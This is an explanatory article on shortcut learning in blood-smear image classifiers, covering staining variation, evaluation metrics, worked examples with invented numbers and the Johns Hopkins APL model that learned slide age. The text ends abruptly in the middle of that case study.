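# Shortcut learning in software that reads blood smears

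## How blood smears are made and how software reads them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data for a reason other than the disease. In software that reads blood smears, the cue may be the colour of the stain, the age of the slide or the laboratory that prepared it. The model can score well on images that share the cue and then fail on a patient whose slide lacks it.

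A blood smear is a drop of blood that a technician spreads thinly on a glass slide, stains, and examines under a microscope. Laboratories use smears to count white cells by type, to look for leukaemia and to find malaria parasites. Each step from drawing the blood to capturing the digital image can change how the same blood looks, and most of the cues that a model can wrongly learn come from these changes.

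### From the tube to the slide

Blood for a smear usually goes into a tube that contains EDTA, a compound that keeps the blood liquid by binding the calcium it needs to clot. According to the review *Microbial interactions of EDTA*, laboratories prefer EDTA for blood counts because it best preserves the cells and their shape.

A technician places a small drop of blood near one end of a slide and pushes it along with the edge of a second slide, leaving a film that thins towards a feathered edge. The cells do not spread evenly. Shean, Mavromatis and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Heat Block Drying on Morphologic Preservation and Staining*, cite earlier work in which the push carried large cells such as monocytes towards the feathered edge, so readers counted 5 to 10% too few of them.

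The film then dries, and methanol fixes it by hardening the cells and holding them to the glass. *Effects of modifying the World Health Organization standard operating procedures* describes a procedure under which a malaria laboratory should stain a thin film within four hours. Fixing the film with methanol first lets it wait until the next day and prevents the grey-blue background that dried plasma otherwise leaves. After staining, the slide goes under a microscope or into an analyser that finds the white cells at low magnification and photographs each one at high magnification.

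### How the dyes produce their colours

Nearly all blood smears are stained with a Romanowsky stain, one of a family of blue-and-red dye mixtures that includes Wright, Giemsa and May-Grünwald-Giemsa. *On the nature of Romanowsky-Giemsa staining* (Wittekind, 1983) identifies the only two necessary dyes as azure B, which is blue and positively charged, and eosin Y, which is red and negatively charged. Each dye binds to material of the opposite charge, so azure B binds to acids such as DNA and RNA, and eosin Y binds to basic proteins such as haemoglobin. May-Grünwald-Giemsa turns RNA, cytoplasm and nucleoli blue, and haemoglobin and the granules of eosinophils orange-red, according to *May-Grünwald-Giemsa stain (MGG)*, a teaching page on the University of Bern's HemoSurf site.

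Nuclei stain purple, although neither azure B nor eosin Y produces that colour alone. Only azure B, which is blue, binds directly to DNA. *DNA Comet Giemsa Staining for Conventional Bright-Field Microscopy* attributes the purple to complexes of one azure B molecule and two eosin Y molecules, which form on the DNA and absorb green light at 552 nanometres. These complexes can detach and make room for new ones, so purple material keeps building up. The shade of a nucleus therefore depends on the proportion of the dyes and how long the slide stays in them, as well as on the DNA.

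A malaria parasite inside a red cell has its own nucleus and cytoplasm, and the same chemistry colours them. The nucleus appears as a red-to-purple dot beside a blue ring or band of cytoplasm, against the pink of the red cell.

### How the same blood can give different pictures

Acidity strongly affects staining because it alters the electric charge of the proteins the dyes bind to. HemoSurf gives pH 6.5 to 6.8 as the best range for May-Grünwald-Giemsa. Three Dutch laboratories that used this stain for malaria reported pH values of 6.8, 7.0 and 8.0 in the survey *Malaria diagnosis in a malaria non-endemic high-resource country*. Teaching slides from the Tata Memorial Centre, a cancer hospital in Mumbai, attribute overly pink smears to a low-pH buffer, excessive washing or the wrong ratio of azure B to eosin, and overly blue smears to weak eosin or a short staining time.

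Laboratories also differ in how they use Giemsa stain. Among 38 laboratories in the Dutch survey, the stain concentration ranged from 2 to 12.5% and the staining time from 5 to 50 minutes. Laboratories with weaker stain tended to leave it on longer, which offsets part of the difference. The survey covered only one small, wealthy country, so the range worldwide may be wider.

The effect of extra dye on the image follows the Beer-Lambert law, which *Adaptive Gray World-Based Color Normalization of Thin Blood Film Images* (2016) applies to stained slides. Absorbance, *A*, is proportional to dye concentration and layer thickness, and the fraction of light that passes through is 10 to the power of −*A*. A nucleus that lets through half of the green light would let through a quarter with twice the dye. The same paper lists causes of colour differences in the microscope and camera: the colour of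 the lamp, filters, exposure, and white balance, which is the camera's correction for the colour of the light. Pandey, AP and colleagues (2020), in *Target-Independent Domain Adaptation for WBC Classification using Generative Latent Search*, point out that networks trained on images from one device often misclassify images from another that a trained person reads easily.

Staining time can affect how accurately software counts parasites. In *Application of Machine Learning in a Rodent Malaria Model*, Yanik, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a program to count malaria parasites in mouse blood, using slides stained with Giemsa for ten minutes. Longer staining darkens debris and other non-specific material, which makes the program more likely to count a speck as a parasite. The team added 100 images from slides stained for 10, 20 or 70 minutes and retrained the program.

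Blood cells change when smearing is delayed. Irding, Landgren and Aardal (2025), in *Time‐Dependent EDTA Effect on Leukocyte Differential Count and Morphology*, kept EDTA blood from 37 patients at room temperature and made a fresh smear every four hours. Readers who did not know the time of each smear scored its quality from 1 to 4. The mean fell from 3.8 at the start to 3.3 at eight hours, 2.8 at twelve and 2.1 at twenty-four. A score of 2 means the smear is good enough for counting cells but too poor for judging their shape. Nuclei became lobed, bubbles (vacuoles) appeared in the cytoplasm, and more cells were dying. The scores are subjective and come from one hospital, but the decline agrees with earlier work and with the International Council for Standardization in Haematology's advice to smear within four hours. Some of these changes resemble myelodysplastic syndrome (MDS), a bone-marrow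 disease in which blood cells mature abnormally, so a delay in transport can make a sample look like MDS.

Heat has a similar effect on red cells. Shean and colleagues dried smears from 13 samples in air, at 37 °C and at 45 °C. The heated slides alone showed fragmented red cells in five cases and abnormally round ones in five. In two patients without blasts (immature cells that suggest leukaemia), the readers counted 1 to 4% blasts, but only on the 45 °C slide. With so few samples, none of the differences was statistically significant, and one or two cells in a count of a hundred may be chance.

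Dye batches differ and stained slides fade in storage, though there seem to be no good published measurements of either effect for blood smears. A slide artefact is anything visible on the slide that preparation or storage put there, such as a stain deposit or a shrunken cell. A batch effect is a way in which slides prepared, stained or scanned together look different from other slides. Either one matters for a model when it correlates with the diagnosis, as can happen when the patients' slides are older than the controls'.

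### What a human reader looks for

The most common task is the differential count, in which a reader sorts at least a hundred white cells by type. Neutrophils have a nucleus with several lobes and fine granules in the cytoplasm. Lymphocytes have a dense, round nucleus with a thin rim of blue cytoplasm, and monocytes have a larger, folded nucleus. Eosinophils have coarse orange-red granules, and basophils have dark violet granules. Readers often disagree about how to classify these cells. *A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* (Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison of 73 technologists in five laboratories with an expert reference. The squared correlation between the technologists' counts and the reference counts was 0.87 for neutrophils, 0.41 for monocytes and 0.32 for basophils, where 1 means that the two counts rise and fall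 together exactly.

To check for acute leukaemia, the reader looks for blasts, which have a large nucleus with fine, open chromatin and often a visible nucleolus. Acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a subtype defined by a fusion of the *PML* and *RARA* genes, progresses quickly and can cause fatal bleeding, so it needs to be identified within hours. Its sign on the smear is an excess of abnormal promyelocytes, which are one step more mature than blasts and often packed with granules.

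For malaria, the reader looks for the purple dot and blue ring inside red cells, estimates what share of red cells carry a parasite, and identifies the species from finer marks. *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies* gives these marks, such as Maurer's clefts in red cells infected with *Plasmodium falciparum*, as a reason to prefer Giemsa to quicker stains. Fine stain deposits can look like parasites, according to the Tata Memorial Centre's slides. Even experienced readers disagree. When four parasitologists estimated infection on the same 19 mouse smears for Yanik and colleagues, their figures had an average relative standard deviation of 43%.

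### What a network learns from labelled images

A convolutional network is a program that turns an image into a score for each possible label. Its first layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image, multiplies each patch of pixels by them and adds up the products. One filter may give a high value at a dark edge, another at a patch of violet. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones, so edges combine into outlines and outlines into something like a lobed nucleus. The filters are learned rather than written by hand, starting from random numbers or from a network trained on other images. The training program compares the network's scores with the correct label, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many thousands of images.

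The training procedure does not specify which parts of an image are relevant, such as the nucleus rather than the background. If the leukaemia slides in a training set happen to be bluer than the healthy ones, a filter that detects blueness reduces the error, just as one that detects blasts does.

The risk of shortcut learning depends partly on how the images are labelled. A cell label names the type of a single cell, such as "monocyte", and an expert has to supply it. A slide usually holds several cell types under the same stain, so its overall tint helps little in telling them apart. A patient label gives the diagnosis, often from bone marrow and genetic tests, and applies to every cell on the slide. It takes far less work per image and can rest on better evidence than a glance at a cell. But software can also learn to associate the diagnosis with anything those cells share, including the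 dye batch and the delay before smearing.

Multiple-instance learning trains a model on a patient's whole set of cell images, with one label for the patient and none for single cells. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, an aggregator merges the lists into one, and a classifier turns the merged list into a diagnosis. Many aggregators take a weighted average and learn the weights, known as attention, during training. A few blasts among hundreds of ordinary cells can then dominate the result, even though no label identifies them as blasts.

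Developers fit a model on a training set and measure it on a test set that they have kept apart, since a large network can memorise its training images. The usual measures are these:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the disease.
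- AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the model's threshold for raising a flag, but the AUC does not. All of these figures apply to the people in the test set. If the test slides share a stain with the training slides, a high AUC does not show whether the model recognises the cells or the stain.

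### Commercial analysers

The software in routine use has a limited task. The best-documented machine is the CellaVision DM96. According to *Performance evaluation and relevance of the CellaVision™ DM96 system in routine analysis*, it takes up to 96 stained smears, photographs between 100 and 400 white cells on each and sorts them into types. An operator then checks the suggested type of every cell and corrects it where necessary.

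The operator's corrections matter because the machine often misclassifies some cell types. In one evaluation that Panozzo and colleagues review, its unaided accuracy was about 96% for neutrophils and lymphocytes, 66% for eosinophils and 62% for basophils. *Evaluation of the accuracy of the CellaVision™ DM96* reports that at a Johannesburg hospital, the squared correlation with manual lymphocyte counts was 0.25 before the operator's changes and 0.86 after them. Blast counts also need correcting. In 34 patients with leukaemia or MDS, the DM96 found blasts in every sample but tended to undercount them, often because it classified lymphoid blasts as lymphocytes. It has no category for the abnormal promyelocytes of APL.

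In newer devices, software still pre-sorts the cells and a person reviews them. *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*, a 2025 study on leukaemia samples, found that pre-sorting performance was moderate to strong for segmented neutrophils, lymphocytes and blasts, but negligible for promyelocytes. *Possibilities and limitations of digital microscopy of blood smear* advises users of the Sysmex XN-3100 to pay extra attention whenever blasts or immature granulocytes appear.

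### Research models that predict a disease

Research has moved on to predicting the patient's diagnosis directly, as with cAItomorph, from a Munich group. In *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort*, Dasdelen, Kukuljan and colleagues (2025) used Wright-Giemsa smears from a single diagnostic laboratory, with each white cell cropped to 144 by 144 pixels. The results below come from the version published in *Leukemia* as *AI-based hematological malignancy prediction from peripheral blood smears* (2026).

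The team collected smears from 6,115 patients and 495 healthy stem-cell donors. After exclusions, mainly of patients already treated with chemotherapy, 1,634 people remained for training and 409 for testing. An encoder called DinoBloom, pretrained on blood-cell images, turns each cell into 768 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that weighs the items in a set against one another, then combines 500 cells into one list of 512 numbers. A classifier uses this list to pick one of eight classes. It was correct for 72% of the test set. Sensitivity was 0.74 for acute leukaemia, 0.85 for myeloproliferative neoplasms (cancers that overproduce mature blood cells) and 0.40 for lymphoma, which often leaves no trace in the blood.

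In the simpler task of telling malignant from non-malignant cases, the model reached a sensitivity of 0.94, a specificity of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.97. It missed about 16 of the 268 people in the test set who had a malignancy and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 141 who did not. It recognised almost all of the 99 healthy donors among those 141, so most of the false alarms must have been among the other 42, who had reactive changes (blood that looks abnormal because of infection, for instance). The model therefore wrongly flagged roughly half of this group, the people for whom a doctor would want the software's help. The team calculates that the model could cut the share of unnecessary bone-marrow samplings from 13.5 to 8.7% while still flagging all 46 acute leukaemias. That benefit has to be weighed against the roughly 16 missed malignancies, all of other kinds.

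The model was also tested on two outside collections. In the first, AML-Hehr, it identified 121 of 129 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. But those smears came from the same Munich laboratory, so this tested the model on new patients more than on new stains. The second, APL-AML, has a visibly different staining background, and the model's sensitivity for acute leukaemia fell to 0.76. The model labelled every patient in APL-AML as having some malignancy, but the collection contains only leukaemia patients, so a model that flagged every smear with that background would have done the same.

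The most puzzling figure is the sensitivity of 0.77 for plasma cell neoplasms, cancers such as multiple myeloma that pathologists typically cannot see in a blood smear. The explanation may be biological, since myeloma protein in the plasma can tint the background and make red cells stack like coins, and either effect might show at the edge of a cropped image. These patients' samples may instead have been handled differently. Image-based prediction outperformed models that used only cell counts, age and sex, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanations, but that comparison does not account for staining and transport.

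## What counts as a shortcut, and what does not

The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one demonstration, the team trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures with the same layout correctly, but did no better than guessing when the team changed the positions, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

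A network could sort the original pictures correctly by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on any test picture with the same layout, so testing on such pictures can't reveal which one the network has learned. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works only on the training images. A shortcut also works on new images from the same source, but fails on images that differ from them systematically. The intended rule works on all three kinds of image.

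This classification identifies a shortcut only once the model fails on new images, but a laboratory would like to find it before then. Such failures can also have other causes, such as a scanner that blurs the chromatin. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines the problem by how the model reaches its answer. It calls a correlation between the label and a feature spurious when the feature is irrelevant to the intended task. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. A correlation can be spurious even if the feature matches the label in every image.

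Applied to blood smears, this gives three conditions. A cue is a shortcut when all of them hold:

- The cue predicts the label in the training data, and would do so again in more slides collected the same way.
- The link between the cue and the label does not run through the disease and its effects on the blood.
- The model's output depends on the cue, so that changing the cue alone changes the output.

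Counting shows whether a cue predicts the label, if the records give each slide's age, stain batch and origin. Testing whether the model's output depends on the cue requires an experiment, such as recolouring an image and running the model on it again. The cue's link to the disease is the hardest to judge, because no statistic computed from the images can show whether it exists. Judging it requires knowledge of how the disease changes blood and how people made the slides.

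Suppose one technician drew blood from patients and healthy people on the same day and treated every tube and slide identically. Any difference between the two groups' smears that would then disappear does not come from the disease, while one that would remain probably does, unless the groups also differ in something else, such as age.

### The old-slide example

Suppose a team collects 500 slides from people with leukaemia and 500 from healthy people. The leukaemia is rare, so most of its slides come from an archive, where the stain has had years to change colour. (Sidhom, Siddarthan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukemia*, faced this problem with real slides.) The invented numbers are these:

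| | Old slides | Fresh slides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Healthy | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rule "old means leukaemia" correctly classifies 450 of the 500 leukaemia slides and 450 of the 500 healthy ones, so its accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC are all 0.90. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the slides for testing, the rule scores about 90% on those too, because they have the same mix of ages.

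A clinic that needs a same-day diagnosis has only fresh slides. On the fresh slides alone, the rule calls all 500 healthy and misses all 50 patients with leukaemia. This failure shows in its sensitivity of 0 and AUC of 0.5, but not in its accuracy, which is still 90% because 450 of the 500 slides are healthy.

A model trained on these slides could learn to read the cells, but slide age can outweigh what they show. Suppose the cells alone give the right answer for 85% of slides, equally often for both diagnoses and at any slide age. An old slide multiplies the odds of leukaemia by 9 (0.90 divided by 0.10), and a fresh slide divides them by 9. Blast-like cells multiply the odds by about 5.7 (0.85 divided by 0.15). A fresh slide with blast-like cells therefore has odds of 5.7 to 9, a 39% probability of leukaemia, so a model that has learned these data perfectly calls it healthy.

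Better evidence from the cells only partly solves the problem. If the cells indicated the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, they would multiply the odds by 19. This would outweigh slide age, and the model would classify the same slide as leukaemia. But it would give a probability of 68% for the fresh slide and over 99% for an old slide with the same cells. A laboratory that set its threshold at 70% would miss every leukaemia case on a fresh slide.

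The training procedure worked correctly in both versions, since it found the most accurate rule for the training slides. Real networks can rely on a shortcut even more than this arithmetic implies. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reviews evidence that models tend to rely on features that are easier to learn or less noisy. A slide's tint affects every image from it, whereas a blast may be one cell in a hundred.

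Nobody seems to have varied the strength of such a link step by step in blood smears, but Kömen, Dippel and colleagues did so with lymph-node tissue in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). They trained classifiers to tell tumour from normal tissue in images from two Dutch hospitals. They raised one hospital's share of the tumour images from 50% to 67, 83 and 100%, and took the normal images in the opposite proportions. The link was always fully reversed in the test images. Accuracy was above 90% after training on the even mix, clearly lower at 83%, and below chance at 100%. The old-slide example, at 90%, would lie between the last two. Because a fully reversed test is the worst case, the experiment shows how far a model can come to depend on the hospital, but gives little indication of how often it would fail in practice.

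Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, likewise found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly the cue and the diagnosis were correlated in the training data. In one of their tasks, detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the misleading cue was the patient's sex.

### Failures that resemble shortcuts

**Data leakage** occurs when information about the test images reaches the model during training. For example, if the training and test sets contain cells from the same slide, the model can learn to recognise that slide. A shortcut can work without leakage, because patients' slides are mostly old even when they were not in the training data. To distinguish the two, the team can retrain the model on a slide-disjoint split, in which no slide supplies cells to both sets. If the score falls, leakage had raised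 it. If the score holds on that split but falls on a test set with equal numbers of old and fresh slides for each diagnosis, the model depends on slide age. Preventing leakage does not prevent shortcuts. Sidhom and colleagues, for example, split their data by patient and still had to deal with slide age.

**Domain shift** is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. It can cause errors even in a model that has learned no shortcut. For example, a network that correctly relies on fine chromatin will fail on a scanner that cannot resolve it. A shortcut can cause errors without any shift, as it does for the 50 fresh leukaemia slides in the team's own collection. A model with a shortcut misses fresh leukaemias and flags old healthy slides in that collection, because those cases break the link between slide age and diagnosis. A model that suffers only from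 domain shift handles those cases well but fails on images from elsewhere.

This comparison is often impossible with published data. Either cause could explain cAItomorph's lower sensitivity on APL-AML, a collection with no healthy people for comparison.

A model trained on **wrong labels** learns the mistakes of whoever supplied them. If readers regularly call certain monocytes lymphocytes, a network that learns to do the same is still using the cells' appearance, as it was trained to do. Relabeling a sample of the images with a better reference, such as a panel of experts or a genetic test, reveals the problem. Where the old and new labels differ, the model's answers match the old ones, even on slides prepared in the usual way. Wrong labels can also create a shortcut. If readers mistake stain deposits for malaria parasites, mainly on darkly stained slides, then darkness predicts the label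 "infected" for a reason other than infection.

**Chance overfitting** is reliance on a coincidence in the training slides. If a study has five leukaemia slides and five healthy ones, and each slide has an even chance of having a certain kind of faint scratch, the chance that the scratch separates the two groups perfectly is 1 in 512. A network has access to many such details, and among a thousand unrelated ones, about two would separate the groups perfectly. Testing on new slides from the same source exposes chance overfitting, because the coincidence does not recur and the score drops. A network that relied on slide age would keep its score, because the slides of the rare disease would still come from an archive. The definition of a shortcut therefore requires that the cue would predict the label again in more slides collected the same way.

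### Hard cases

Colour is part of the evidence for malaria in a stained blood smear. The purple dot inside an infected red cell is the parasite's nucleus, and a mature human red cell has no nucleus of its own. This difference would remain if every slide were handled identically, so a model that looks for the dot is using a sign of the disease. But the overall purple of the image becomes a shortcut if the infected slides in the training set happened to stay in the stain longer. The developer can test for this by darkening whole images, both infected and uninfected, and checking whether the model starts to find parasites in uninfected cells.

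A model that looks for any purple dot, whatever its shape, will also flag stain deposits. Geirhos and colleagues would probably call this a shortcut, since they apply the term to networks that recognise a cat by the texture of its fur and ignore its outline. Under the three conditions, however, it is an incomplete rule, because the parasite links the dot to the label. The difference affects the remedy. Balancing the training slides for stain colour would not help such a model, but adding examples of stain deposits labelled as harmless might.

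Platelets are an indirect sign of APL, because the gene fusion that defines the disease is in white-cell precursors. But PathologyOutlines, a pathology reference site, lists a high risk of disordered clotting throughout the body, and clotting involves platelets. Sidhom and colleagues pointed to this effect when they found that platelet images helped to predict APL. If they are right, the gene fusion leads to the clotting disorder, which affects the platelets, and the cue is legitimate. The cue may still be unspecific, because other illnesses can disturb clotting too. Platelets also take up stain, however, so old stain would change their colour regardless of the disease. Comparing platelets from APL and other leukaemias on slides of the same age would separate the two explanations.

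Storage produces the opposite problem, a cue inside the cell that has nothing to do with the disease. Irding and colleagues saw bubbles in cells from blood that had waited for hours. If patients' samples travel overnight from other hospitals while healthy samples are collected on site, those bubbles predict the diagnosis. They are a shortcut, even though a map of the model's attention would highlight the cell, which is where a haematologist looks. Some of the same changes are real signs of MDS, so no list of permitted features can solve the problem. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the particular set of slides. If the cells of some disease deteriorated faster than healthy cells after the same delay, the extra damage would result from the disease and would not be a shortcut.

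Hospital patients and healthy volunteers differ in many such ways at once. Patients may be older, take medicines, have infections, and give blood on a ward instead of at a donor centre. Some of these factors change the slide and some change the blood itself. Ransohoff (2005), in *Bias as a threat to the validity of cancer molecular-marker research*, warned that bias can be large enough to invalidate results of this kind, and argued that researchers must show through a study's design, conduct, interpretation and reporting that it is not biased.

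Whether a sign of infection is a shortcut depends on what the model is supposed to detect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of a bird photograph, whose background is irrelevant to identifying the bird but relevant to identifying its habitat. Signs of infection are likewise relevant in a model that separates ill people from healthy ones. In a model meant to detect leukaemia they are a shortcut, because they show that a person is ill but are not necessarily caused by leukaemia. This may partly explain cAItomorph's many false alarms among people with reactive changes, although reactive blood can also resemble cancer.

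The survey distinguishes correlations created by how people gather data from those that exist in the world. Slide age in the example is the first kind, while a patient's age can be the second. If a cancer is more common in older people and blood shows traces of a person's age, those traces would correlate with the cancer even in a perfectly collected dataset. But the cancer does not cause them, so a model that relies on them has learned a shortcut by this definition, though one that may continue to work in the clinic.

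The last case concerns mutations that tend to occur together. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with mutation A also have mutation B, compared with 10 of 100 patients without A. A model that can detect only the effects of B, and reports A whenever it finds them, is right for 85% of the 200 patients: the 80 with both mutations and the 90 with neither. It misses the 20 who have only A. It also reports A in the 10 who have only B, who might then receive a drug whose target they lack. The model uses only biology, most of it cancer biology, but it predicts A from the effects of B rather than from those of A.

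The evidence that models do this comes from tumour tissue. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) conclude that predictions of biomarkers from tissue images cannot replace molecular tests but may, with caution, help to decide who needs one. Another option is to make the overlap between alterations explicit. *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* describes a model that predicts several alterations at once and examines the tissue patterns they share. The model did better than single-target models for some alterations, but predicting two mutations together does not by itself separate their effects.

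### The argument from accuracy

If a shortcut can keep working, one may ask why anyone should object to it. The argument has three premises:

1. A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis, whatever cue produced it.
2. Accuracy on the test set shows how often the model will be correct for the patients of the laboratory that uses it.
3. The conditions in that laboratory will stay as they were when the developers tested the model.

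It follows that a model's cues do not matter once its test accuracy is high.

The argument is stronger than it may sound. Doctors use drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Geirhos and colleagues themselves accept that a medical model need not follow the human rule, since the aim may be to do better than people. A defender can also insist that the model be tested on a large, random sample of patients from the laboratory that will use it. None of their slides would have been used in training, genetic tests would confirm each diagnosis, and sensitivity and specificity would be reported separately. Accuracy in such a test is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in that laboratory, whichever cues the model uses.

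A diagnosis is useful only if it adds to what the doctor already knows, although patients do largely benefit from correct answers regardless of the cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise the hospital system, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. A doctor already knows which hospital she works in, so if she treats the network's output as independent evidence, she counts the same fact twice and becomes too confident.

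*Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* found that, in colorectal tumours, age, sex, organ and the side of the bowel predicted mutations in *NRAS* and *PIK3CA* about as well as deep learning did. A model should therefore be judged by how much accuracy it adds over such simple facts. Its value also depends on the alternatives. In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026) for a study of tumour biomarkers, a reviewer doubted that oncologists would accept a 90% accurate prediction when they can order the direct test.

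The premise that the test set represents future patients is the weakest of the three for most research models. Developers usually split one collection at random, so the test slides share any accidental patterns in the collection. In the old-slide example, slide age is linked to leukaemia only because the team used an archive, and the link disappears in a clinic, where every slide is fresh. The defender's ideal test set would also contain only fresh slides, and the slide-age rule would have a sensitivity of 0 on it. The model therefore fails even by the standard of the argument's strongest form. The argument is persuasive only for shortcuts that are present in the laboratory as well as in the dataset, such as traces of a patient's age.

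Such links can also change after the test. A cue that depends on the courier or the stain supplier lasts only as long as the contract. The APL gene fusion will still affect promyelocytes when the contract ends, although a new scanner may make the effect harder to see. A laboratory can monitor accuracy and withdraw the model when it drops. This works well for common findings that somebody checks anyway, but poorly for missed cases of a rare disease, because people whom the model has cleared seldom get the bone-marrow or genetic test that would expose the error. Sidhom and colleagues put the number of APL cases in the United States at 600 to 800 a year. Each case is an emergency, and a single hospital may wait months for enough of them to notice a fall in sensitivity.

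A laboratory that knows which cues a model depends on can retest it when those cues are likely to change. For example, it can retest a model that depends on stain colour when it changes stain suppliers, and one that depends on fine chromatin detail when it changes scanners.

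## The leukaemia model that learned the age of the slides

The clearest documented shortcut in blood-smear software comes from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. In 2021 a team there published a network that distinguishes APL from other kinds of acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). While building it, the team found that the network was using the age of the slides.

### Why speed matters in APL

APL is an emergency, but it is also among the most curable leukaemias, because all-trans retinoic acid makes the abnormal promyelocytes mature. Other leukaemias don't call for this drug. *Deep learning identifies Acute Promyelocytic Leukemia in bone marrow smears* (Eckardt, Schmittmann and colleagues, 2022) reports early death rates below 10% in many clinical trials but about 20% in patient registries, which include older and sicker people.

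A genetic test for the PML-RARA fusion confirms the diagnosis of acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL). Sidhom and colleagues explain that the result can take days, because many hospitals run the test in weekly batches or send the sample elsewhere, and that even a 48-hour delay increases deaths and complications. Doctors therefore start treatment on suspicion of APL. A smear is available almost at once, but even specialists find the signs of APL on it hard to read. These signs include coarse granules, two-lobed nuclei and Auer rods, which are needle-shaped inclusions in the cytoplasm. A program that recognised APL on the smear could avoid the wait for the genetic result.

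### The patients and the two models

The team found 34 patients with APL and 72 with other forms of AML, all with genetic results. For each patient, it used the first smear from admission, prepared with Wright stain. A CellaVision DM100 analyser photographed up to 200 white cells per smear.

The team then divided the patients by date. The discovery group, used to build the model, contained the 82 patients from before January 2019, of whom 22 had APL and 60 had other AML. The validation group contained 24 later patients, 12 with each diagnosis.

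The first model classifies one cell at a time. Four convolutional layers process the image, the next step keeps each filter's highest value across the image, and the final layers turn those values into a score. The patient's score is the average of the cell scores. In training, every cell from an APL patient has the label "APL", even a normal lymphocyte. The team trained one version on immature myeloid cells only and another on all cell types.

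The second model uses multiple-instance learning. It has the same layers, but it averages the cells' scores inside the network and compares only the average with the patient's diagnosis. A normal lymphocyte from an APL patient can therefore get a low score without counting as an error. In each round of training, the model received 25 randomly chosen cells from each patient.

To measure performance within the discovery group, the team trained 100 networks, each on a random three quarters of the data, and tested each one on patients left out of its training. It put all of a patient's cells in either the training set or the test set. For the later patients, it combined the predictions of all 100 networks.

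### How slide date became a clue

APL is so rare that the team had to search through many years of records to find enough cases. In the discovery group, which ends in December 2018, every patient from before 2018 had APL, so all 60 patients with other AML must date from 2018. Wright stain changes colour slightly with age and varies between preparations, so a network could learn to associate the tint of an older slide with APL.

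Sidhom later described on a Springer Nature community site how the team noticed this. When they collected the slides, they did not realise that they had linked APL to slide age. They found out when they applied integrated gradients, a method that marks the pixels with the most influence on a network's output. The account does not describe what the marked images looked like. The team chose to find a way to make the network ignore slide age rather than drop almost a third of the APL patients from the training group.

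The paper and Sidhom's own account differ on how old the slides were. According to the paper, the hospital saw all 106 patients between 2010 and 2020, while Sidhom describes going back over 20 years. The paper is the more formal record, and 2018 is the dividing line either way. But a 20-year-old stain may look more different from a recent one than an eight-year-old stain does.

It is also unclear from the paper's methods how much the stain had aged when the smears were photographed. The team took its images from the hospital's CellaVision database. If the analyser photographed each smear when the patient was admitted, the stain was fresh in every picture, and the difference between years would come from dye batches, staining procedures or the camera. If someone photographed archived slides later, fading would contribute too. The shortcut works the same way in either case, but the remedy may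 differ. Matching slides by their age in storage, for example, would not correct for a change of camera.

### What the date alone could score

The paper does not give the number of APL patients from before 2018. "Almost a third" of 22 is about 7, which gives the following rough distribution.

| Period | APL | Other AML |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | about 7 (estimate) | 0 |
| 2018 | about 15 (estimate) | 60 |
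| 2019 to 2020 | 12 | 12 |

On this estimate, the rule "a slide from before 2018 means APL" would find 7 of the 22 APL patients in the discovery group (32% sensitivity) with no false positives (100% specificity). The AUC is the probability that the rule ranks a randomly chosen APL patient above a randomly chosen patient without APL, with ties counted as half. The 7 older APL cases rank above every patient without APL, and the other 15 tie with them, so the AUC is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5, or 0.66.

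This is much weaker than the invented example of 500 old and fresh slides, in which slide age alone reached 0.90. A network that used only the date would have had mediocre results, so one that could also read cells might have used the date to improve its score without this being obvious.

The estimate could be too low. Fifteen patients with such a rare disease would be a lot for one hospital in 2018, and the validation group has only 12. If 11 of the 22 cases predated 2018, the rule's AUC would be 0.75. The team published the images with a table of information about them, so if the table includes dates, anyone could replace the estimate with a count.

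### Blurred cells as a third class

To discourage the network from using slide age, Sidhom's team made a blurred copy of every training image and trained the network to sort images into APL, other AML and blurred. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine detail such as chromatin texture but barely changes the overall colour. The team claims that training this way forced the model to learn the shape of the cells instead of the staining.

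The claim is partly right. A network that uses only colour cannot solve the new task, because each blurred image has the same tint as its sharp original. But a network that detects both colour and sharpness can still use the shortcut by separating out the blurred images and then labelling the sharp images with an old tint as APL.

The estimated numbers show how well this works. Take one image per patient, which gives 82 sharp images and 82 blurred copies:

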